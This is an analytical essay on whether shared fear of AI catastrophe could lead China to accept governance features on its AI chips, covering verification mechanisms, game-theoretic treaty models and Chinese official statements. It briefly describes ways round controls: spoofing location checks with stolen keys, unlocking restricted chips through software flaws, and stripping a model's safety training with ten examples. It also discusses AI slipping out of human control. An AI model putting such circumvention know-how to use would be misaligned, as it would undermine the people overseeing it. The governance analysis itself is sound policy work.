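# Could shared fear of AI catastrophe lead China to accept governance of its AI chips?

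## What chip governance would ask of China

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. It performs simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and developers connect thousands of these chips to produce a single large model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, such as the H100, and Huawei's Ascend series leads among Chinese chips. Chip governance means rules that authorities enforce partly through chip features that report or restrict where and how the chips run.

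Chip governance appeals to policymakers because chips are physical. Unlike an algorithm, which can be copied in seconds, a chip has to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. A government can therefore find large stocks of chips, keep them from particular buyers and measure how much computing they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) starts from those properties and rates 20 mechanisms that researchers have proposed.

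Most of the proposals concern American chips. China now makes its own, and no foreign government can order Huawei to add a reporting feature to the Ascend, so Beijing would have to choose to do so. One reason it might is a fear it could share with Washington that AI systems will slip out of human control, or that terrorists and criminals will get hold of dangerous ones. How much China would accept because of that fear depends first on what the features would require.

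### What the features do

Location verification gives evidence of where a chip is by timing its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip holds and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Each server's timing defines a circle around it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that congestion and indirect routing make the estimate less precise. These delays widen the circles but cannot make a distant chip look near. If the secret key were stolen, a distant chip could look near because another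 machine could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat key theft as the main security problem.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported chips. The US chip industry's trade association called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

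Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its own state or the work it has run. Nvidia's H100 has the basic parts: keys fused in at the factory, a start-up check that accepts only signed control software, and a sealed-off area of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. Nvidia built these for cloud customers who want to keep their data private, but under chip governance a developer could use them to show that it had run a particular safety test without handing over the model.

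Metering counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs. Regulators care about the total because it roughly tracks how capable a model is, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Regulators now rely on the developer's own figure. With metering, each chip would sign its count, and a verifier that knew of all the chips involved could add up the counts.

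A renewable operating licence goes further because it can stop the chip. The chip needs a digital key from some authority, and the key expires after a set time or amount of work. Without a new one, the chip slows down or halts. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared such keys to the product licences that unlock paid software.

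The most ambitious design combines all of these. In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and everything going in or out of the chip passes through it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this "guarantee processor" open source so that rival states can inspect it. The processor could prove claims about the chip's work or enforce agreed rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The rules might be set by the owner alone or by a quorum of states. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), examines the international uses, including when such an agreement between states would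 be stable.

Ansari's scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". None of the five features earns the top rating.

| Feature | Ansari's rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Spoofing by a well-equipped adversary |
| Attestation | Near-term on existing commercial features; requires R&D for use against states | Commercial versions do not cover training across many chips |
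| Metering | Requires R&D | Existing counters serve debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Renewable licences in hardware | Requires R&D | States object to a remote switch in foreign hands |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D | Nobody has fabricated one or attacked it physically |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. By these ratings, the features that a treaty between rivals would rely on most are the least mature. Ansari estimates that they are six to eight years away or more, including development and the time for new chips to replace old ones. Physical inspection could begin sooner. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, not engineering, as the main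 obstacle. It describes the most immediate objection as the question of why leading AI nations would accept verification in their chips at all.

### The gap that Chinese chips leave

CNAS could assume in 2024 that a few allied countries held the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, but that assumption has quickly become outdated. It meant that every leading chip would carry the features if those countries agreed.

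Building a model takes two main stages. In pre-training, which needs much more computing power, the model learns from enormous amounts of data. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions. Running the finished model for users is called inference. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in mid-June 2026 that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. By the end of November, China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had trained a model of 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips and no Nvidia ones, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan fully trained its LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators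 and that ByteDance has pre-trained a series of open models on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, also plans to train its next model on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Chi and Xu write for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper that has reason to present self-reliance as a success, but their article also quotes the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, who called limited computing power the biggest constraint on his company's newest model. Sales figures also suggest that China's large domestic chip industry does not yet meet demand. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports market data showing that Chinese makers supplied 1.65 million, or 41%, of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China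 in 2025, while Nvidia supplied 55%. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000.

Wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity has to be under control. This is the starting principle of *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Suppose two governments forbid training runs above a certain size and enforce the limit through Nvidia's chips. If a Chinese company can reach the forbidden size on Ascend chips, the limit binds only those who use Nvidia's, and anyone who wants to escape it has a reason to buy Ascend chips instead.

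Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and tight security preserved America's lead, Washington could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, without China's consent, at least for a time. The evidence from 2026 does not rule this out. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s, and the Chinese clusters are smaller and use weaker chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, and Chinese output is growing. Without an agreement with Beijing, Washington would have to preserve its lead despite both trends.

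### Four levels of acceptance

China's acceptance of chip governance could range from making a statement, to adding features to its chips that remain under its own control, to allowing outside verification, to submitting to outside enforcement.

If governance went no further than a statement, Beijing might sign a declaration that AI chips should be secure and that humans must stay in control of AI. The declaration would not give outsiders any information about data centres or require Huawei to change its chip designs.

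If a Chinese agency held the keys to the chips' governance features, a ministry might require every new Ascend chip to report its location and computing work to a regulator in Beijing. The state would learn a good deal about its own companies, but foreign governments would see only what Beijing chose to publish and could not tell whether it had exempted a military data centre.

Outside verification would let a foreign or joint body check China's chips itself. Chips in declared data centres might respond to timing challenges from servers that this body runs, while its inspectors visit to count the chips. How much China would reveal depends on the method. Inspectors would need to enter the building and would want to leave cameras there, whereas an on-chip check may reveal only a chip's general location. Meter readings could show a rival the size and timing of a training run. The flexHEG designers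 hope to reduce that disclosure to a single verified claim, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing. Even so, an honest count of chips would reveal a large part of China's national computing capacity.

Outside enforcement would let other states disable China's chips. A council of states might issue operating licences every few months, and Chinese chips would slow or stop if it withheld them. China would give up control more than information, and a seat on the council would not restore that control. Any single member could halt China's chips if renewal needed unanimous approval, and a coalition could if it needed a majority. If China could veto any decision to withhold its licences, the rule would no longer bind it. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative even if the engineering succeeds, because so many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage over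 them.

Only the last two levels close the gap for anyone outside China. Features under Chinese control could still be useful within China, for example by keeping chips away from criminals, and a later agreement could open the same hardware to foreign verifiers.

### Three risks under one name

Petrie and colleagues separate several dangers that officials and researchers often group together as "AI risk," and they concede that all of them are speculative to some degree. Three matter here, and they give China different reasons to act.

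Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The danger comes from what developers themselves build, and it crosses borders. If China limits only its own training, it is still exposed to a system built in California. Petrie and colleagues expect competition to increase the danger, since states and companies in a race have an incentive to give their systems more autonomy and less supervision. A verified limit on training is the chip feature that addresses this danger, and it has to cover China's rival as well.

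Non-state misuse means terrorists, criminals or other private actors using AI to cause large-scale harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Location checks can make it harder to divert chips to them, and a flexHEG could confine a powerful model to approved chips with its safeguards in place. A government can do much of this on its own territory without revealing anything to foreigners.

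States themselves create the danger of military accident or escalation. An army that fears falling behind may field AI before it is reliable, and a malfunction or misread signal could start or widen a conflict. Chip features help least with this danger. Petrie and colleagues say it is very difficult to ensure that nobody replaces a verified chip in a weapon once fighting begins.

Besides these dangers, each side fears that the other will win, which is not a shared fear. This fear can push a government that is behind towards an agreement, or away from one if it expects to catch up. A Chinese warning about AI may refer to any of these dangers, or to content that threatens the Communist Party's hold on public opinion. Evidence that China is concerned about one is weak evidence that it is concerned about another.

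### Who would decide in Beijing

The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, would almost certainly have to approve any foreign access to Chinese chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and public AI services, and it summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the electronics and telecoms industries and would be the natural agency to write a technical requirement for domestic chips. The Ministry of Commerce runs China's export controls and trade talks, so it would handle any bargain that exchanged chip features for access to American technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs would negotiate an international agreement. TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, issues the AI Safety Governance Framework and could write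 a specification long before any law required it. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, can advise and talk to foreign researchers but does not regulate.

These bodies have different jobs, and a statement by one does not commit the others. A diplomat's warning about catastrophe is weak evidence of what the industry ministry would demand of Huawei.

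### Inferring a motive

Nobody outside the leadership can observe why China does something. What an outsider can do is ask how likely an act would be if fear of catastrophe were driving policy, and how likely if it were not. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the weight of the evidence:

odds of the motive after the act = odds before × (likelihood of the act with the motive ÷ likelihood without it)

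In an invented example, a government that fears AI catastrophe gives a speech about AI safety with a probability of 90%, and one that does not fear it gives the same speech with a probability of 80%, because the speech pleases foreign audiences and requires no sacrifice. The ratio is 1.1, so a listener learns almost nothing from the speech about whether the government is afraid. If the fearful government would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres with a probability of 30% and the other with a probability of 3%, the ratio is ten, and admitting them is much stronger evidence of fear. Political scientists call the speech cheap talk and the admission of inspectors a costly signal.

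An expensive measure would not by itself show that China fears AI catastrophe. Fitting meters to every Ascend chip would be expensive, but a government might pay for it to watch its own companies or to direct scarce computing power to favoured projects. If China accepted location checks in return for better Nvidia chips, that would be evidence that it wanted the chips. To be evidence of fear, a measure has to involve a sacrifice that these other motives would not justify, such as a verified limit on China's own largest training runs without a trade concession in return.

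A warning in an internal party document, or one that officials later turn into a binding rule, is harder to ignore than a line in a conference speech. Even leaders who were truly frightened of losing control of AI might reject a foreign feature on China's chips if they believed that it hid a backdoor or that the Americans would cheat, so a refusal would not prove that they lacked that fear.

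## When shared risk is enough in theory

A government that fears AI catastrophe still has to judge whether an agreement would leave it better off than a race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can provide a rough estimate. Aarne and Petrie use it in a small model of a treaty that relies on flexHEG, the tamper-resistant unit that could prove compliance with rules about a chip's work or enforce them.

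### Cheating as a gamble

The model has two players, which can stand for the United States and China. Each either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it, for instance by training a forbidden AI model in a hidden data centre. Once the other side finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without limits.

If both comply, each receives a payoff of 1. Winning the race is worth *W*, losing it is worth 0, and a catastrophe is also worth 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *p*. If it does not, the side that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Cheating is therefore worth *W*(1 − *p*)*q* on average, and the agreement is stable if

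*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider a case where *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1. The left side becomes 1.35*q*, so cheating is not worthwhile as long as *q* is below 0.74. A government would need to put its odds of winning at nearly three to one before it broke the agreement. Those odds depend mostly on how soon the other side would notice. If chips or inspectors reveal a violation quickly, the cheater gains little head start and *q* stays near one half.

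Stricter enforcement does not always make the agreement more stable. If the agreement only verifies what chips do, both sides still own unrestricted chips and could use them for forbidden work as soon as it collapsed. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, a side that found a software flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed restricted, and *q* might rise sharply.

The result is very sensitive to *W*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. *W* is near 1 for a state that is content with its present position, and might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra resource equally. At *W* = 2 and *p* = 0.1, *q* has to stay below 0.56, so detection would need to be fast.

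If the risk *p* is high enough, cheating is not worthwhile whatever the value of *q*. Even a cheat who was certain to win would expect only *W*(1 − *p*), which is less than 1 when *p* > 1 − 1/*W*. The threshold is one third for *W* = 1.5 and one half for *W* = 2. Aarne and Petrie concede that this part of the model is unrealistic, because a state with a commanding lead could slow down and use some of the lead to work on safety, reducing *p* until cheating was worthwhile again.

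At the other extreme, if nobody believes in catastrophe, *p* is zero and the condition becomes *q* < 1/*W*, or 0.67 in the example. A state with less than a two-thirds chance of winning would still join, because the loser of a race loses more than the winner gains. Two equal rivals would each expect 0.75 from racing and 1 from the agreement, and a state with a 30% chance of winning would expect only 0.45 from racing. If China is behind, the model predicts that it would join for fear of losing to America, so its signature would not be evidence that it feared AI itself.

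The leading state is harder to persuade. A state with an 80% chance of winning expects a payoff of 1.2 from a race without catastrophe, so it joins the agreement only if it puts *p* above 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leading state.

### What joining costs

The model makes joining the agreement look easier than it would be. It assumes that states give up nothing by complying and that the agreement removes all the danger. It also treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction, although Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather be conquered by a rival than destroyed by AI.

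To include what is missing, let *s* be the loss of security from joining, *L* the value of losing the race, and *r* the residual risk, or the chance of catastrophe with an agreement in force. Joining is then worth (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*), and racing is worth (1 − *p*)(*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*), where *q* is now the chance of winning an open race. Nobody has measured these quantities for China, and the values below are only illustrative.

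Take *s* = 0.2, *L* = 0.5, *W* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.4, which describes a country that is behind but still has a fair chance. A race without catastrophe is worth 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, so joining pays if

0.8(1 − *r*) > 0.9(1 − *p*)

With a perfect agreement, *r* is zero and China joins once its leaders put *p* above 0.11. If they put *p* at 0.2, the right side is 0.72 and *r* has to be below 0.10, so the agreement must more than halve the risk.

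When the security cost doubles to 0.4, even a perfect agreement attracts China only if *p* is above one third, so at *p* = 0.2 no agreement is good enough.

| Leaders' estimate of *p* | Highest acceptable *r* if *s* = 0.2 | Highest acceptable *r* if *s* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No agreement pays | No agreement pays |
| 20% | 10% | No agreement pays |
| 30% | 21% | No agreement pays |
| 40% | 32% | 10% |
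| 50% | 43% | 25% |

If *s* were below 0.1, China would accept a perfect agreement even without any fear of catastrophe, because the agreement would be worth more than the 0.9 China expects from racing. Fear matters only when *s* is higher. A declaration would barely reduce China's security, and features under Chinese control would reduce it only a little, so China could accept either without much fear. It would need a higher *p* to accept outside verification, and a higher one still to accept outside enforcement.

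In their work on older weapons treaties, political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. The balance is hardest to strike when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on this work in *The Manhattan Trap* and conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because such a project would need enormous data centres that outsiders could recognise.

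Chip governance falls between these two cases. The loss of security, *s*, would be fairly low if a rule covered only the largest training clusters. It would rise if the rule covered every AI chip, because that would include the chips used by banks, hospitals and the army.

### The risk that chips can remove

A leader can be terrified of AI and still have little reason to accept chip governance, because the choice depends on how much lower *r* is than *p*. Suppose one leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and thinks chip governance would reduce it to 45%. With *s* at 0.2, joining is worth 0.44 and racing 0.45, so this leader refuses. A second leader puts the risk at 20% but expects the agreement to cut it to 5%. Joining is now worth 0.76 and racing 0.72, so this leader signs despite being less afraid of AI than the first.

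A verified limit on large training runs would do much less about models that people have already downloaded than about new ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that reduced versions of freely released models run on consumer hardware, outside the data centres that inspectors might visit. Meters on large clusters would also fail to register very small training jobs. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20.

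A freeze also doesn't make existing systems safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers whose capabilities can advance faster than safety research. In the model, the danger depends on how far the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research, so it persists during a pause until safety research catches up. A late agreement would therefore start with a high *r*.

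Residual risk could also grow as algorithms improve. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that actors will eventually be able to develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, chip governance would delay the risk, and its value to China would depend on what both countries do in the meantime.

### The leadership's own estimate

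The *p* in these sums is whatever the decision-makers believe it to be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise note that states in their model act on the danger they perceive. Aarne and Petrie base their figure of 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They doubled the 5% because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race. Politburo members may never have seen that survey, or may think the researchers are wrong.

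Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up. Most of this evidence comes from outside China, so it is a weak guide to opinion in Beijing.

Aarne and Petrie count loss of control, misuse and war as one probability, *p*, so no one could tell from a high Chinese *p* which of these dangers the leaders feared. In their model, leaders who worried only about war over AI would behave exactly like leaders who worried about losing control of it.

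The leadership also has to estimate *r*, which means judging whether the chip features work and whether America's chips carry them. An American warning will not settle either question, because the leading side has an interest in persuading its rival to slow down. Beijing therefore has reason to trust its own scientists and its own evidence of accidents more than anything Washington says.

### The stag hunt and its critics

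Some shared dangers call for enforcement, while others call only for reassurance. Enforcement is needed in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Reassurance is enough in a stag hunt, named after a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter will wait for the stag if he trusts the others to do the same, and otherwise will go after a rabbit.

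Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. They say one country's use of an AI model does not leave less for the other, so both can gain from commerce and from avoiding mistakes such as an escalatory spiral. This argument fits chatbots better than weapons, since two countries cannot both hold military dominance.

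Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, supply a test that takes the prize seriously. Two countries are developing AI that could replace people at most or all economic and military tasks, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability *x*. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if

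(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the shared cost *c* is larger than the left side, mutual restraint becomes stable, although mutual racing remains stable. Suppose *x* is 0.3 and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. A country then gains 2 by accelerating against a restrained rival, so restraint can hold once *c* is above 2. Root (2026) likewise concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

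How large *p* must be depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Aarne and Petrie's threshold of one third comes from the same arithmetic with milder stakes, since in their example winning adds 0.5 to the value of cooperation and catastrophe subtracts 1. A very small risk would therefore be enough for a leadership that saw extinction as incomparably worse than any defeat, while one that saw defeat by America as nearly as bad would need a large one.

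The essay also quotes two critics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave the country behind for good. He expected any arms control agreement in a tight race to be very unstable. Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a country can own nuclear weapons without using them. With advanced AI, he says, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." He thinks the victim of a secret project would have no chance to retaliate, so deterrence fails unless *p* is well above 50%.

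Ash's figure holds only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good, which few people would accept. His point about retaliation is stronger. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the threat of a renewed race discourages cheating only if the other side discovers the cheating while it can still catch up. If the other side discovers it after the decisive system is running, it is too late to catch up, and *q* is close to 1.

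Katzke and Futerman answer that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack to stop a state from building it, and losing control of it would be ruinous for the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman assume this advantage for the sake of argument. A Chinese leadership that expected AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, would have less reason either to race or to accept a treaty against racing.

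Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and that the story of a race comes mostly from American sources. If so, besides joining an agreement or racing, China could carry on as it is, selling and using AI while it watches what America does. An agreement would have to be better for China than carrying on, as well as better than racing.

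### Doubt about American compliance

A stag hunter needs to know how likely the others are to stay at their posts. The table gives invented payoffs for China.

| | America complies | America cheats |
|---|---|---|
| China complies | 10 | 0 |
| China races | 6 | 1 |

If America complies with probability *c*, complying is worth 10*c* to China and racing is worth 5*c* + 1, so China should comply once *c* is above 20%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The worse a mutual race is, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will comply.

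This conclusion depends on how much a side loses if it complies and the other cheats. If being the only one to comply would leave China permanently at America's mercy, the 0 in the table might become −10, and China would need to be 73% sure of American compliance. Shared fear makes a race less attractive, but it doesn't reduce the loss from being cheated.

American policy gives a cautious planner some reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips, which does not look like the conduct of a government consistently racing.

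Hidden progress makes the doubt worse. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can keep new abilities secret for a time, because a developer that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Chip features could help, but only if American chips carry them too and China can check them. An arrangement that opened Huawei's chips to inspection but relied on an American assurance about Nvidia's would increase China's security risk without helping it judge whether the United States was complying.

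Trust becomes less important above a certain level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, two developers race. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because each would rather hold back than help cause a disaster. They built the model for companies that care only about profit, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

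### Free-riding and second place

When a danger threatens everyone, each side is tempted to let the other reduce it. Suppose that American restraint alone would lower the risk from 20% to 12%, and that China's participation would lower it further, to 5%. With the earlier illustrative values, joining is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 to China and staying out is worth 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79. China therefore stays out and still gets most of the reduction in risk. Its actual incentive to stay out would be stronger, because its chance of winning would improve while America held back.

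The usual answer to free-riding is to make restraint conditional. If America would stop only when China did, China would join rather than face an open race worth 0.72. Aarne and Petrie build this condition into their model by assuming that the agreement collapses as soon as one side discovers cheating. Free-riding is also harder between two leading powers than among two hundred countries, because each power is responsible for a large part of the danger.

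*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no single state can manage among the main reasons for rivals to work together. It also describes how a country with a technological lead may share safety technology out of self-interest, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety technology in this way would make both countries safer. But it would also lower *p* for China even if China stayed outside an agreement, which would weaken one of its reasons to accept controls on its chips.

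In one of the stable patterns that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader pauses once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. If China behaved like this follower, it might sincerely fear the danger and still put off any limit until it had caught up.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing state has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will join a mutual pause. The model gives a race a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, technological uncertainty is low, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning when both sides make equal effort, their formulas imply that the leader will join once catastrophe is about 0.6 times as bad as victory is good. The trailing state will join only if catastrophe is about 2.6 times as bad as victory is good. In Aarne and Petrie's model, by contrast, the leader has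 to fear catastrophe more than the trailing state does.

The two models disagree because they assume different agreements. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement gives both sides an equal payoff of 1, which is a good deal for a country that would probably have lost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause leaves the contest undecided and the leader ahead, so the trailing state gives up its best chance of overtaking and gains only safety. Chip governance could resemble either agreement. A limit on the size of any single training run would apply equally to both countries, while a freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage.

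Being locked into second place works like an extra security cost. If it took another 0.2 off the value of joining, China would again need to put *p* above one third for even a perfect agreement to be worth signing. Expecting to catch up also raises the *p* required. If Chinese leaders thought their chance of winning would soon be 60%, they would value a race without catastrophe at 1.1, and with the security cost at 0.2 they would need *p* to be above 0.27. If the United States has that 60% chance today, it faces the same calculation, so whether it would accept an agreement that let China draw level would depend on how much it feared catastrophe.

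## What Chinese leaders and policy documents say about AI catastrophe

No Chinese leader has published an estimate of *p*, the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe. Outsiders have to infer it from speeches, diplomatic papers and the Communist Party's reports of closed meetings, most of which serve other purposes. Leaders use speeches at the United Nations to court developing countries, and the Party uses reports of Politburo meetings to tell officials and companies what to work on. But Chinese officials choose their words carefully, and their wording on AI has changed since 2023.

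### Early warnings, 2023 to January 2025

At a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, compared badly regulated AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He called misuse by terrorists a significant threat to peace. He also told leading technology companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Xi made no similar request in his 2026 speech in Shanghai.

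Zhang wanted testing throughout a system's life and clear accountability for companies, but he did not say who would press the stop button. Nor did he propose a renewable operating licence for chips, which would allow a chip to be stopped by withholding renewal. In the same speech, he accused "a certain developed country" of forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' technology. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China nine months earlier. Since the speech, China has often warned that AI could escape control while also calling on the United States to stop withholding technology.

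Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The ministry wrote that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity" and that developers should ensure AI "always remains under human control". It called for countries to work together against misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It also said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems, a concern that has more to do with the security of governments than with catastrophe.

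The Initiative is most easily read as leaving each government to monitor its own companies, because the ministry asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Two other lines might still encourage supporters of chip governance, since a meter on a chip would fit both. In them, the ministry says it wants AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and it supports developing "technologies for AI governance".

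Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, came closer to the logic of the race models in January 2025, while answering questions from World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab at the forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai (2025), Ding said that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. He also said that the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity offered valuable experience. Those precedents differ on inspection, which matters most for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and Ding did not say which he had in mind.

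In his best-known line, Ding compared AI to a car on a motorway to argue that safety allows a country to go fast. China Daily (2025) reported him as saying that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator." In a fuller translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Ding adds that China develops AI mainly to transform its economy and will not join in unrestrained international competition. He may well have meant it, but China was behind and short of chips, so it also had an obvious interest in persuading others to compete less.

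### Two Politburo sessions

Every few weeks the Politburo holds a study session, where an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi gives a speech. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He also urged the country to "win superiority in the field of AI", master high-end chips and build more computing infrastructure.

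Specialists disagreed about how significant the warning was in a *Forum* on the session published by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. The report mentioned neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, noted that the leadership had called AI risks "unprecedented" for the first time and had given safety a whole paragraph, but that Xi had not described any particular risk. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo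 had discussed the dangers of the most advanced models.

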